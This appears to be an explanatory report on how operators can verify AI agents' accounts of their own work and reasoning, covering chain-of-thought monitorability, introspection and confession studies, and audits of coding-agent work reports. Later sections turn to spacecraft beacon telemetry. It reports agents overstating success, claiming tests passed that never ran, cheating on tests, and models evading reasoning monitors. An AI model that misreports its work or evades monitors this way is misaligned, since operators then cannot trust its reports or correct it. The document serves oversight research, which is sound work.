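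Decoders did poorly at the task closest to an operator's question. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change that behaviour. Claude could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including a natural language autoencoder, but none improved its predictions. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behaviour.

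For an operator, a decoder is mainly a source of leads. If its output mentions avoiding detection, an engineer can rerun the task with the monitoring removed from the prompt and see whether the model still deletes the evidence. Only people with access to the activations can use a decoder, which excludes most customers who use a model over the internet. Decoding the activations at every token of a long job would also be very expensive.

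### Asking the model about itself

A person can sometimes report a reason that no observer could see. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can do anything similar. Lindsey requires that a model's report about itself be correct, that it depend on the internal state it describes, and that the model couldn't have worked it out from its own earlier output. Correctness alone isn't enough because a model that correctly says it is a language model may only be repeating something from its training.

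He planted a known state in Claude models available in 2025. He recorded the activations after a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern for "dust". He then told the model that somebody might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the thought correctly.

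Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. He also asked the model unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that the injections didn't make it say yes more often.

With these rates, a "yes" from the model is much more informative than a "no". Suppose there are 200 trials, half with an injection. The model would answer "yes" in about 20 of the trials with an injection and "no" in the other 180 trials, 80 of which would also have one. A "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

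Later experiments suggest that models detect an injection more reliably than they identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found a detection rate of 32% or higher for 242 of them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two models with public weights, Qwen and Llama, which raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 trials respectively. The models often detected that something had been added but named the wrong concept, which counts as a miss under Lindsey's stricter measure.

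These results all concern concepts that researchers planted, which never happens in normal use. An operator is more likely to ask what the agent tends to do, for example whether it would give up a correct answer if a user objected. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine sets of tests. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

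But when the researchers asked the same models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. A model's behaviour matched other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) better than it matched the model's own predictions. The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with estimates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for an agent in general.

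Training can help somewhat. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their prompt changes, and the models became better at predicting how new changes would affect their own answers, including in the hint test. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its behaviour changed that behaviour, so the model partly described an earlier version of itself.

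### Training models to confess

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried to train models to admit misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a confession as a second output after the main answer. Training scores the main answer on correctness, helpfulness and other qualities, but scores the confession only on honesty. If a model cheats on a test and confesses, the confession raises its reward and doesn't lower the main answer's score.

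OpenAI sorts the results into four groups by whether the model followed its instructions and whether it confessed to breaking them. On average, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Because that figure includes cases where the model followed its instructions, the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some tests of hacking, the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations.

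Models can also confess to things they don't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned ordinary models about traits nobody had trained into them, such as making up citations. On four of these traits, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. An operator needs to know this rate for the model in use before acting on its confessions. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of its jobs and always confesses, but falsely confesses in 20% of the rest, only about one confession in 21 is true.

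A model can't confess a mistake it doesn't recognise. According to VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, missed confessions came mostly from confusion, often over ambiguous instructions, and not from deliberate deception. Asking for a second account doesn't seem to replace the training. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model prompted to fill in a structured record alongside its main answer repeated the answer's content in the record.

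Training a model to confess may also change how it does its main work, because both outputs come from the same network. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

### How much weight to give the written reasoning

Of the three sources, the chain of thought is the easiest for an operator to get. Researchers call it monitorable if a person or another model can read it and detect the behaviour they are looking for. An unfaithful text can still be monitorable, for instance if it leaves out the professor's hint but includes an explicit plan to delete the backups. A monitor may also fail to make good use of a text that contains everything it needs.

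Li and colleagues found the second problem in their security tests. They gave a jury of three language models the code, a model's reasoning and final answer, and the correct answer, and asked whether the analysis was right, partly right or wrong. For one model's analyses, the jury was correct 42% of the time, while always answering "right" would have been correct 53% of the time. Of the 34 wrong analyses from three models, the jury marked only 4 as wrong. In one that it missed, the model claimed that a hidden end-of-text character would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, although the error couldn't happen because all the functions involved stop at that character.

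The best argument for reading a model's chain of thought is that models need it for hard problems. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current models use the chain of thought to compute step by step. A model planning a long job writes down intermediate results and reads them back later, so the text is part of how it reaches its decision. A hint about a multiple-choice question, by contrast, can change the answer without affecting any of the steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a supporting experiment in which monitoring worked better when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning than when a cue mainly affected the final answer. The low rates in the hint tests may therefore understate how much the reasoning reveals about a long job, but they are still a reason for caution about short decisions.

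This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. OpenAI still monitors the chain of thought, but says the results underline the need for other ways of auditing models.

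Developers are also working on models that do part of their reasoning in activations instead of text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) says it is unclear how much this reduces what a monitor can detect. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that further training made the reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models where earlier training had damaged it. An operator should therefore repeat any test of the chain of thought whenever the provider changes the model.

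An alarming chain of thought is stronger evidence than a harmless one. If an agent writes that it will disable a failing test to make the build pass, the operator has good reason to stop it and look at the test. If a monitor finds nothing suspicious in the text, the agent may have left something out or the monitor may have missed something. For an action that is hard to undo, the operator still needs the log of tool calls and, where possible, a rerun.

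| Source | What the operator observes | What the operator infers | Test that could refute the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The text the model wrote before it acted | The reasons in the text led to the action | Change the stated reason in the input, or edit the text, and rerun many times. The inference fails if the action stays the same. |
| Activations | A probe's score, a list of words or a decoder's description | The network represented something and used it in the decision | Remove or swap that representation, and make random changes of the same size for comparison. The inference fails if the behaviour changes no more than it does with the random ones. |
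| The model's answers about itself | A prediction, a claimed reason or a confession | The answer reflects something about this particular model | Change the internal state and ask again, or compare the answer with measured behaviour. The inference fails if the answer doesn't follow the change, or if other models' answers predict the behaviour just as well. |

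## Checking the reports AI agents write about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a job, its operator usually gets a work report. The report might include claims that the agent edited three files, that the tests pass and that the bug is gone. These claims are mostly about facts rather than reasons, so the operator can check many of them against the log without knowing what happened inside the model.

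### The plan, the log and the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records an agent leaves: a plan stating what it will do, a log of its tool calls, and a report, which is its final message to the user. The agent writes the plan and the report but not the log, though it has some influence over the log because it chooses which commands to run and how much of their output to print.

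The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real coding work. Developers opt in by installing a tool that logs their sessions with agents such as Claude Code and links each session to the code they commit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a release with 5,851 sessions. The developers are early adopters working in public repositories, so the results may not carry over to a company's private code.

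Because prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model extract the planned steps and the report's claims, then sorted everything into six action types, such as reading, writing and executing a command.

### Omission mostly measures brevity

Omission is the share of logged actions that the report doesn't refer to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by at least one claim) / (all logged actions)

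The average omission score was 0.906, so a report referred to roughly one action in eleven. Each claim can match at most one action, which limits how low the score can go. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if all four claims are true and match different actions, omission is 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. If three of them match, it is 1 − 3/59 = 0.949, the study's median. The average is lower because some sessions were short.

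A report that says "I updated all 12 places that call this function" covers twelve edits, but the formula counts only one. A report that omitted nothing would list every file the agent opened, which an operator wouldn't want. A more useful figure than the overall average would cover only the actions an operator needs to know about. For example, the log contained 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletes, and the figure could be the share of those that the reports mentioned.

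Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability by giving a model only the report, asking it to list the types of action the agent had taken, and comparing that list with the log. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is right) and recall (how much of the log the list covers). The average score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

Short lists also lower this score, and the instructions encouraged them by telling the model not to pad its list with plausible guesses. A list of four correct actions has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/59, which gives an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127. With five correct actions, the F1 is 0.156. The median score is therefore about what a short, accurate list would get.

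Two other findings don't depend on this limit. After adjusting for the number of actions and claims, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an operator can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the work will need correcting. About 63% of the claims in reports were about actions, 32% were about outcomes and 5% were about things the agent had not done. Operators most need to check claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", but a list of actions often can't confirm them.

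### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions are in the plan, but only one is in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtract the report's overlap with the log from its overlap with the plan, which here gives 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

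In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was exactly zero, and 38.7% of the scores were positive. But scores rose as agents departed from their plans (slope b = 0.771). On average, the score was 0.77 higher when an agent had carried out none of its plan than when it had carried out all of it in order.

Part of this slope comes from the arithmetic, because the maximum possible score rises as an agent departs further from its plan. If the log contains the whole plan in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the score can't be above zero. In general, the score can't exceed the number of planned steps missing from the log divided by the number of claims in the report. In the example, one missing step and two claims give a maximum of 0.5.

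Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got nearly the same slope (0.731) after controlling for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove the limit. One way to measure the limit's effect is to pair each plan and log with a report of the same length from a different session. If the slope stayed near 0.77, most of the drift would come from the arithmetic.

The six action types can also hide drift. One agent reported "All tests pass" when the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. Searching and testing both count as executing a command, so the comparison finds a match.

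How strongly reports drift is therefore uncertain, but the false test claim is a good reason to look first for planned steps that are missing from the log and check whether the report lists them as done. A missing step isn't in itself a sign of bad work. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and developers were no more likely to change the code later when an agent had departed from its plan.

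### How often reports contain false claims

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. That figure leaves out errors the developer missed or fixed without objecting, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false. The findings do suggest that agents seldom correct themselves. Among the episodes that were visibly resolved, 91% needed the developer to push back, and the agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3%.

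Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, came closer to measuring how often reports are unfaithful by sampling them whether or not anyone had complained. They selected one report per session from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions and compared 435 of them with the earlier conversation and tool records. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that clearly went beyond what the records established. A claim didn't count as unfaithful just because a test was missing.

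Reporting a wrong file count and reporting a deployment that never happened both count as unfaithful claims, so the 37% figure is not the share of jobs that failed. Yang and colleagues also caution that the figure describes their sample, not the whole collection.

A small number of reports contained most of the unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues later tested a detector on 2,356 claims from the reports, of which 484 were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims could have contained at most 148 of these, so at least 336 came from the 57 reports with three or more. An operator who finds one false claim in a spot check should therefore check the rest of that report.

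### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted the claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one. The share of errors in each category may be different for errors that nobody noticed.

Claims that overstated success made up 69.3%. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes waiting for approval. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request came from a contributor's copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

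Another 13.3% misreported something the agent had done or observed. In one report, the agent wrote that the number of pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14, but it had added four files to the original six, which makes ten.

In 8.3% of cases, the agent cited real evidence, but it was about something else. For example, after pushing a fix, one agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result listed an older version. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

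The other category, at 12.4%, is faulty technical explanations. In one case, an agent was trying to find out why an app played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal, and the agent stated as fact in its final report that this component carried no audio. None of its observations pointed to that component in particular. A reader could settle such a claim from the log only if the agent had bypassed the component, changed nothing else, and checked whether the sound came back.

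Correcting these errors took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. Errors that nobody challenges are a larger risk, because the next person or agent to work on the code may rely on the report.

### Admissions of failure are more reliable

Agents can report their results accurately when there is a clear test of success. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on expressing advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Of 2,969 reports on whether a problem was solved, 2,959 were correct. An ordinary work report contains several claims, many of which have no such test.

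All ten errors in *AutoformBench* were false claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build or improve other agents, found the same pattern. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Both papers found few errors, but the results suggest that an operator with little time should accept admissions of failure and check claims of success.

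### Why two automated checks performed so differently

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to check agents' claims automatically. Fixed rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged the claims that the rules couldn't match. The researchers then judged 99 of the claims the model had judged, by hand and without seeing its verdicts. They found support in the log for 36. The model had accepted 66, including 37 that the researchers rejected, and had rejected only 7 that they accepted.

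Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The adjudicator had rated 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but the researchers drew no conclusions from that figure. It and the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues don't confirm each other, because Yang and colleagues counted reports with at least one unfaithful claim, not individual claims.

Yang and colleagues had much better results with FaithDetector, which they built with GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and checks each one against the records for the four kinds of error above. It caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, giving a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%. On the same scale of agreement as the adjudicator, these results work out to a kappa of about 0.86.

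The two checks had different tasks. The adjudicator received only the claims left after the rules had matched the easy ones, and it chose from a list of actions in the session. FaithDetector checked both easy and hard claims and had access to the earlier conversation and the tools' output. The output matters for a claim like "all tests pass", because a test command appears in the log even if half the tests fail.

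The studies also differed in how they treated claims that the records couldn't settle. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to label every claim as supported or unsupported, so "the bug is fixed" counted as unsupported if no action in the log backed it up. Yang and colleagues left such claims out, which probably made the detector's task easier.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms depend on this choice of standard. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file. The file was missing before the installation, and the installation succeeded, but nobody checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the installer normally creates that file, so they counted FaithDetector's warning as a false alarm, although it would have been correct under a stricter standard.

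The procedure a model follows also seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and just asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them, with a precision of 78.75%. They note that the comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's procedure caused the difference, and that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

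Both studies used SWE-chat, so they are not independent evidence about agents in general. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions in the release Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used transcripts from simulated customer service, where the standard is firmer because a program can check the database for a refund, whatever the agent told the customer. Five language models read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had completed its task. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Confident closing statements made the models more likely to judge the task complete, whether or not it was. The same tendency might explain why the adjudicator was lenient, though nobody has tested this.

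Advani's judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Hiding the agent's closing message from the judge gave the best result, and this is easy to do in any automated check of whether a task is complete.

A checker's explanation can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In one test in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts.

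### Linking each claim to its evidence

An operator, or a program working for one, can check a report in six steps:

1. Split the report into single claims. "Deployed and healthy" is two claims.
2. Link each claim about an action to the tool call that carried it out. If the agent says it did not do something, search the log for a call that did.
3. Link each claim about an outcome to the check that verified it. An edit shows that the agent changed the code, but not that the change worked.
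4. Make sure that the check covered the delivered version and the right target, such as the production server and not a test copy.
5. Read the full output of the check.
6. Mark every claim that is still without evidence as "unverified", and note which check would settle it.

The fourth step would have exposed the "healthy" deployment of the old version. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a similar rule in its audits, accepting a claim only if the delivered version of the code ran successfully in the real project. In *AgentSWE*, four of the contradicted reports said that code worked or that the agent had verified it, although the final version of the code, or the relevant part of it, had never run.

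The fifth step exists because of cases like one that Yang and colleagues describe. An agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". That left a line recording 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print the same line even when it finds problems.

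*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs its checking model to label a claim "unverified" when it can't run the decisive check, and to say why. The label doesn't mean the claim is false, since a check that crashed or never ran is no evidence either way.

If an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the links have to lead to the second agent's log, not its summary. Baumann and colleagues found this kind of delegation in 48% of Claude Code sessions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

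*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that draws these links as a graph. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. The graph showed that the first run had tested the function's main behaviour and that a later test had covered missing inputs, so a reviewer could see how much each test established. A language model draws the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that they can be incomplete or wrong, so the tool lets reviewers open the original records with one click.

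### A five-line report

Suppose an online shop logs customers out while they are paying, and an agent has to fix this and put the fix live. Version A of the code is running when it starts. The agent creates version B, tests it, makes further edits to create version C, and then writes this invented report:

1. "Raised the session timeout from 5 to 30 minutes in auth.py."
2. "All tests pass."
3. "The fix is live and the service is healthy."
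4. "Checkout no longer logs customers out."
5. "I changed no other files."

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the timeout | Call 12 made the edit, and version C still has 30 minutes | Supported | Nothing |
| All tests pass | Call 15 passed 48 tests on version B. Call 17 then edited auth.py again | Unverified for version C | Run the tests on version C |
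| The fix is live | Call 20 returned "deployment queued". Call 21 found version A running | Contradicted at the time of call 21 | Check which version is running now |
| The service is healthy | Call 21 returned "healthy", but for version A | Unverified for version C | Repeat the health check when version C is running |
| Checkout no longer logs customers out | No call tested checkout | Unverified | On version C, log in, wait more than 5 minutes and pay for a test order |
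| Changed no other files | Call 18 edited settings.yaml | Contradicted | Compare versions A and C to list every changed file |

Only one of the six claims is accurate as written, although the edit, the 48 passing tests and the healthy service were all real. How much the operator needs to check depends on what they plan to do next. If they plan to tell customers that the problem is solved, checking the test order matters more than checking the list of files.

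Operators can also ask agents to write reports that are easier to check. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had failed, and found far fewer false claims of success when the models had to report their evidence in a structured form. But an agent can still fill in the form wrongly, so the program that keeps the log should supply the version numbers and test results.

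A better report on the shop's website would be only slightly longer: "I raised the session timeout to 30 minutes in auth.py and also edited settings.yaml (version C). 48 tests passed on version B, but I haven't rerun them on C. C is queued for deployment, and production was still running version A when I last looked. I haven't tested checkout." The operator can then run the tests on version C and stop the deployment if any fail.

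## Reporting over a scarce or delayed link

A vehicle can record far more than it can send. Suppose it has 200 channels and stores a four-byte value for each of them every minute. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, that makes

200 × 4 bytes × 43,200 = 34.56 MB

If the vehicle then has a ten-minute contact at 1 kilobit per second, it can send 600,000 bits, or 75 kB, which is about 1/460 of what it recorded. Compression helps because many channels barely change from one minute to the next, but it won't shrink the data 460-fold without losing detail.

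A hundred decision traces of 200 bytes each take 20 kB. To fit a trace into 200 bytes, the software has to write codes such as "constraint 7" instead of sentences, so the operator needs the code table for the software version on board. The traces also leave out anything that no decision used. For example, if a connector is slowly corroding and no rule uses its temperature, even accurate traces won't show the problem.

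The remaining 55 kB could go on any one of these:

- 68 snapshots of all 200 channels, one every ten or eleven hours. A voltage dip lasting an hour would probably fall between two of them.
- The lowest and highest value of every channel on each day, which takes 48 kB. The operator would learn how deep the dip was, but not when it happened or whether another channel moved at the same moment.
- Every reading from ten channels for 23 hours. This is the best choice if the operator already knows which ten channels and which day to ask for.

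Link speeds vary a great deal. *Data Collection*, a Johns Hopkins APL page on the New Horizons mission to Pluto, gives a rate of about 38 kilobits per second when the spacecraft passed Jupiter and an average of about 2 kilobits per second after Pluto.

 

The radio's lowest setting is much slower, at 6.36 bits per second, and the requirement after the flyby was at least 600 bits per second, according to DeBoy, Haskins and colleagues in *The RF Telecommunications System for the New Horizons Mission to Pluto*. The table compares these rates with the top speed of the acoustic modems in MIRIAM's loch trials.

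| Link | Rate | Data in ten minutes | Time to send 34.56 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Horizons, slowest setting | 6.36 bit/s | 477 bytes | 503 days |
| New Horizons, minimum required after Pluto | 600 bit/s | 45 kB | 5.3 days |
| The example above | 1 kbit/s | 75 kB | 3.2 days |
| New Horizons, average after Pluto | 2 kbit/s | 150 kB | 1.6 days |
| Acoustic modem, maximum | 13.9 kbit/s | 1.04 MB | 5.5 hours |
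| New Horizons at Jupiter | 38 kbit/s | 2.85 MB | 2 hours |

At the slowest setting, a ten-minute contact can carry two decision traces. On a link with less capacity, an engineer has to consider messages of a few bits.

### Four tones from Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One was the Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment, in which the spacecraft assessed its own health and sent one of four radio tones to show how urgently it needed contact. In *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues define the tones as follows.

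| Tone | Offset from the carrier frequency | What the ground should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 kHz | Nothing | All functions work as expected |
| Interesting | 25 kHz | Make contact when convenient | A device reset itself to clear an error |
| Important | 30 kHz | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft may get worse or lose data | Memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | 35 kHz | Make contact immediately | An engine mounting is stuck |

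A choice among four tones carries two bits (log₂ 4 = 2), enough to indicate how urgently the spacecraft needs attention but not why. "Important" could mean a nearly full memory or a hardware failure. The operator can't tell which, but does know to book a large antenna soon. DeCoste and colleagues prefer to think of the tone as a command from the spacecraft to the ground. They warn against thinking of it as a small amount of telemetry, because that makes it easy to argue that a little more would be better.

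A weak signal can carry such a short message. The receiver measures the energy at each of the four tone frequencies over short intervals, corrects for drift, and adds up the results over up to 1,000 seconds. It then picks the strongest tone, or reports "no signal" if that tone is below a threshold. Sue, Wyatt and colleagues estimate in *A New Approach in Spacecraft Monitoring* that conventional reception would need a signal 15 decibels stronger, or about 30 times the power. A small antenna can therefore do the daily check, which leaves the large ones free for other spacecraft.

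Mission teams must set the deadlines beforehand. Sue and colleagues suggested two weeks, one week and two days for the three tones that call for contact, while JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* mentions a month and a week for the middle two. The events that trigger a tone can also change. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues say a device reset might count as urgent early in a mission but only interesting once engineers understand it. An operator reviewing old tones needs to know which version of the table was on board at the time.

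In Sue and colleagues' design, the spacecraft repeats the same tone each day, without acknowledgement from the ground, until its condition changes or a command resets it. A missed reception therefore delays the report by a day but loses no information.

### Choosing what goes into a summary

When a tone signals that a spacecraft needs contact, the operator needs more information than the tone's two bits. Software on Deep Space 1 prepared a summary of the time since the last contact and sent it in order of priority. It began with an overview that included information such as how many channels had crossed their limits. It then sent "episodes", which covered the period around each crossing in more detail, with data from that channel and causally related ones. Occasional snapshots of every channel filled the gaps, and data that engineers had specially requested came last.

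The limits therefore determined what the operator would see, and they took months to get right. The experiment's team first set them just outside the lowest and highest values since launch. When the software was switched on in February 1999, several channels were out of limits within hours. Many of the limits were in physical units, but the spacecraft stored the data as raw sensor numbers.

The team converted the limits and tried again in March. Some sensors that could only read from 0 to 255 then reported negative values because another part of the flight software treated their numbers as signed, turning 128 into −128 and 255 into −1. After a partial workaround, a few temperature channels still raised alarms because the spacecraft really was getting colder as it moved away from the Sun.

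Later alarms had subtler causes. The onboard software could check values every second, much more often than the spacecraft sent them to Earth, so it detected brief peaks that engineers on the ground normally missed. Turning the spacecraft to photograph asteroids for navigation also pushed temperatures and power readings outside their usual range. The engineers confirmed this was expected, and the team applied the limits for manoeuvres to these turns.

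Separate limits for cruising, thrusting and manoeuvring can be much tighter than a single pair that must cover the worst case. But when the team asked the spacecraft's engineers for limits, it generally got one set for everything. DeCoste and colleagues also tried limits that a statistical network had learned from normal data. In ground tests, these caught an unexpected heater switch-on that nobody had described to the software. In flight, with only ten temperature sensors, they produced three alarms, of which two were false and one was still unexplained when the report came out.

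An episode could also be too coarse for diagnosis. It held ten samples, two minutes apart, because the team feared that repeated alarms would fill the telemetry buffer. For the next version, they planned 20 samples, six seconds apart, with a cap on repeated episodes from one channel. This would show a sudden fault in far more detail, but it would cover about two minutes instead of about twenty, so it might miss the start of a slow build-up.

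The most serious weakness is that the summary may not explain a shutdown. Late in development, engineers separated the beacon software from the fault-protection software, which controls when to shut things down. The beacon software then selected data for the summary using its own, simpler rules for what counted as a fault. As a result, the summary could leave out the reading that made the fault protection stop the engine. DeCoste and colleagues recommend using the same detection rules for both.

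### What the flight tests covered

Between January and April 1999, the ground station received all four tones when they were sent on direct command. In three further tests in April, the onboard beacon software set the tone, and the detection engineer didn't know in advance which one it would be. The station identified the tone correctly each time, though all three tests used the same 25 kHz tone.

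These tests showed that the tones could get through, but not whether the spacecraft would choose the right tone in an emergency, because the team never enabled the software that would have sent "urgent" automatically. The flight team also didn't rely on the summaries to judge the spacecraft's condition.

The savings are also a projection. Without tones, the extended mission would have used an eight-hour and a four-hour contact each week, or 48 hours of antenna time every four weeks. With tones, DeCoste and colleagues expected to replace the shorter contacts with half-hour tone checks and drop every other long one. That would leave 18 hours and cut the cost from $29,198 to $10,950. Slightly more than half of the saving comes from dropping the long contacts, which operators can do only if they trust a "nominal" tone enough to go two weeks without telemetry.

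### New Horizons in hibernation

New Horizons has used beacons routinely. It spent much of its journey to Pluto in hibernation, with most systems off, and sent Earth a weekly tone. DeBoy and colleagues report that four tone frequencies on either of two carriers allow eight settings. *No Sleeping Back on Earth!* (Stern, 2017) mentions seven tones in use, from "green", meaning all was well, to various shades of "red". The team saw only a handful of reds in about 250 weeks of hibernation before Pluto.

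NASA (2026) reports that the spacecraft's longest hibernation, which ended in June 2026, lasted 321 days and that every weekly tone was green. Even with eight possible settings per tone, about 46 tones carry at most 138 bits, less than a tenth of one 200-byte decision trace. The tones were enough because the spacecraft is mostly switched off during hibernation and has few decisions to make.

A green tone means that the onboard checks found nothing wrong. Even a long run of green tones gives no information about faults that the checks don't cover. When New Horizons comes out of hibernation, it therefore sends data on its own health before the science data it collected during hibernation.

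### What to send first

A contact can end early, so the order of the messages matters as much as their total size. For most autonomous systems, a sensible order is:

1. Urgency: whether the operator has to act, and by when.
2. Present state: position, energy, current task and any failed parts.
3. Departures from the plan.
4. The reasons for those departures.
5. Bulk data, when the operator asks for it.

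In the 75 kB example, the urgency might take one byte, a snapshot of all 200 channels 800 bytes, forty event records covering the departures 50 bytes each, and the hundred decision traces 20 kB in total. At 1 kilobit per second, the operator has the urgency and the state after about seven seconds, the departures after 23 seconds, and all the traces after just over three minutes. The other seven minutes are free for whatever the operator requests.

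State comes before reasons because the operator may have to act on it at once. A vehicle with 8% of its battery left needs a command to come home, regardless of what drained the battery. Departures from the plan come before ordinary events because the operator already has the plan and can assume the rest of it went ahead unless something suggests otherwise.

Reporting only departures from the plan relies on the vehicle to detect them. If its position estimate has drifted by 300 metres, it may record every survey line as followed and report no departures. Its state message should therefore include some readings that don't depend on the estimate, such as water depth under the vehicle, which the operator can compare with a chart. The vehicle should also send a few randomly chosen traces of decisions that it recorded as going to plan, in case the filter is hiding a problem.

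The order in which a system sends its data should change before a dangerous step, when anything still on board might be lost. New Horizons couldn't communicate with Earth while it observed Pluto at close range. *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023) describes how the team had it send "failsafe" samples on 12 and 13 July 2015, with the best observations so far from each instrument. If dust had destroyed the spacecraft during the flyby, scientists would still have had those. Once it had survived, the team could retrieve the data more slowly, getting a compressed version before the end of 2015 and the full set by late 2016.

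### Answering the next question in advance

MIRIAM's operator could ask why the vehicle was spiralling up, wait, and ask again. At 3,500 metres, the modems' maximum range, sound takes a little over two seconds each way, so a conversation is slow but possible. When New Horizons was at Pluto, a question and its answer took 8 hours and 49 minutes, so three questions, each depending on the previous answer, would have taken more than 26 hours. By June 2026, they would have taken over 53 hours, not counting the time to think or to get an antenna.

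The New Horizons team faced this limit on 4 July 2015, when the spacecraft went into safe mode three days before its flyby commands were due to start. Bowman reports that the team had time for four round trips of signals. They planned a recovery that used three and kept one in reserve. If diagnosing the fault had taken two more questions, each needing its own round trip, the recovery would not have fit in the time left.

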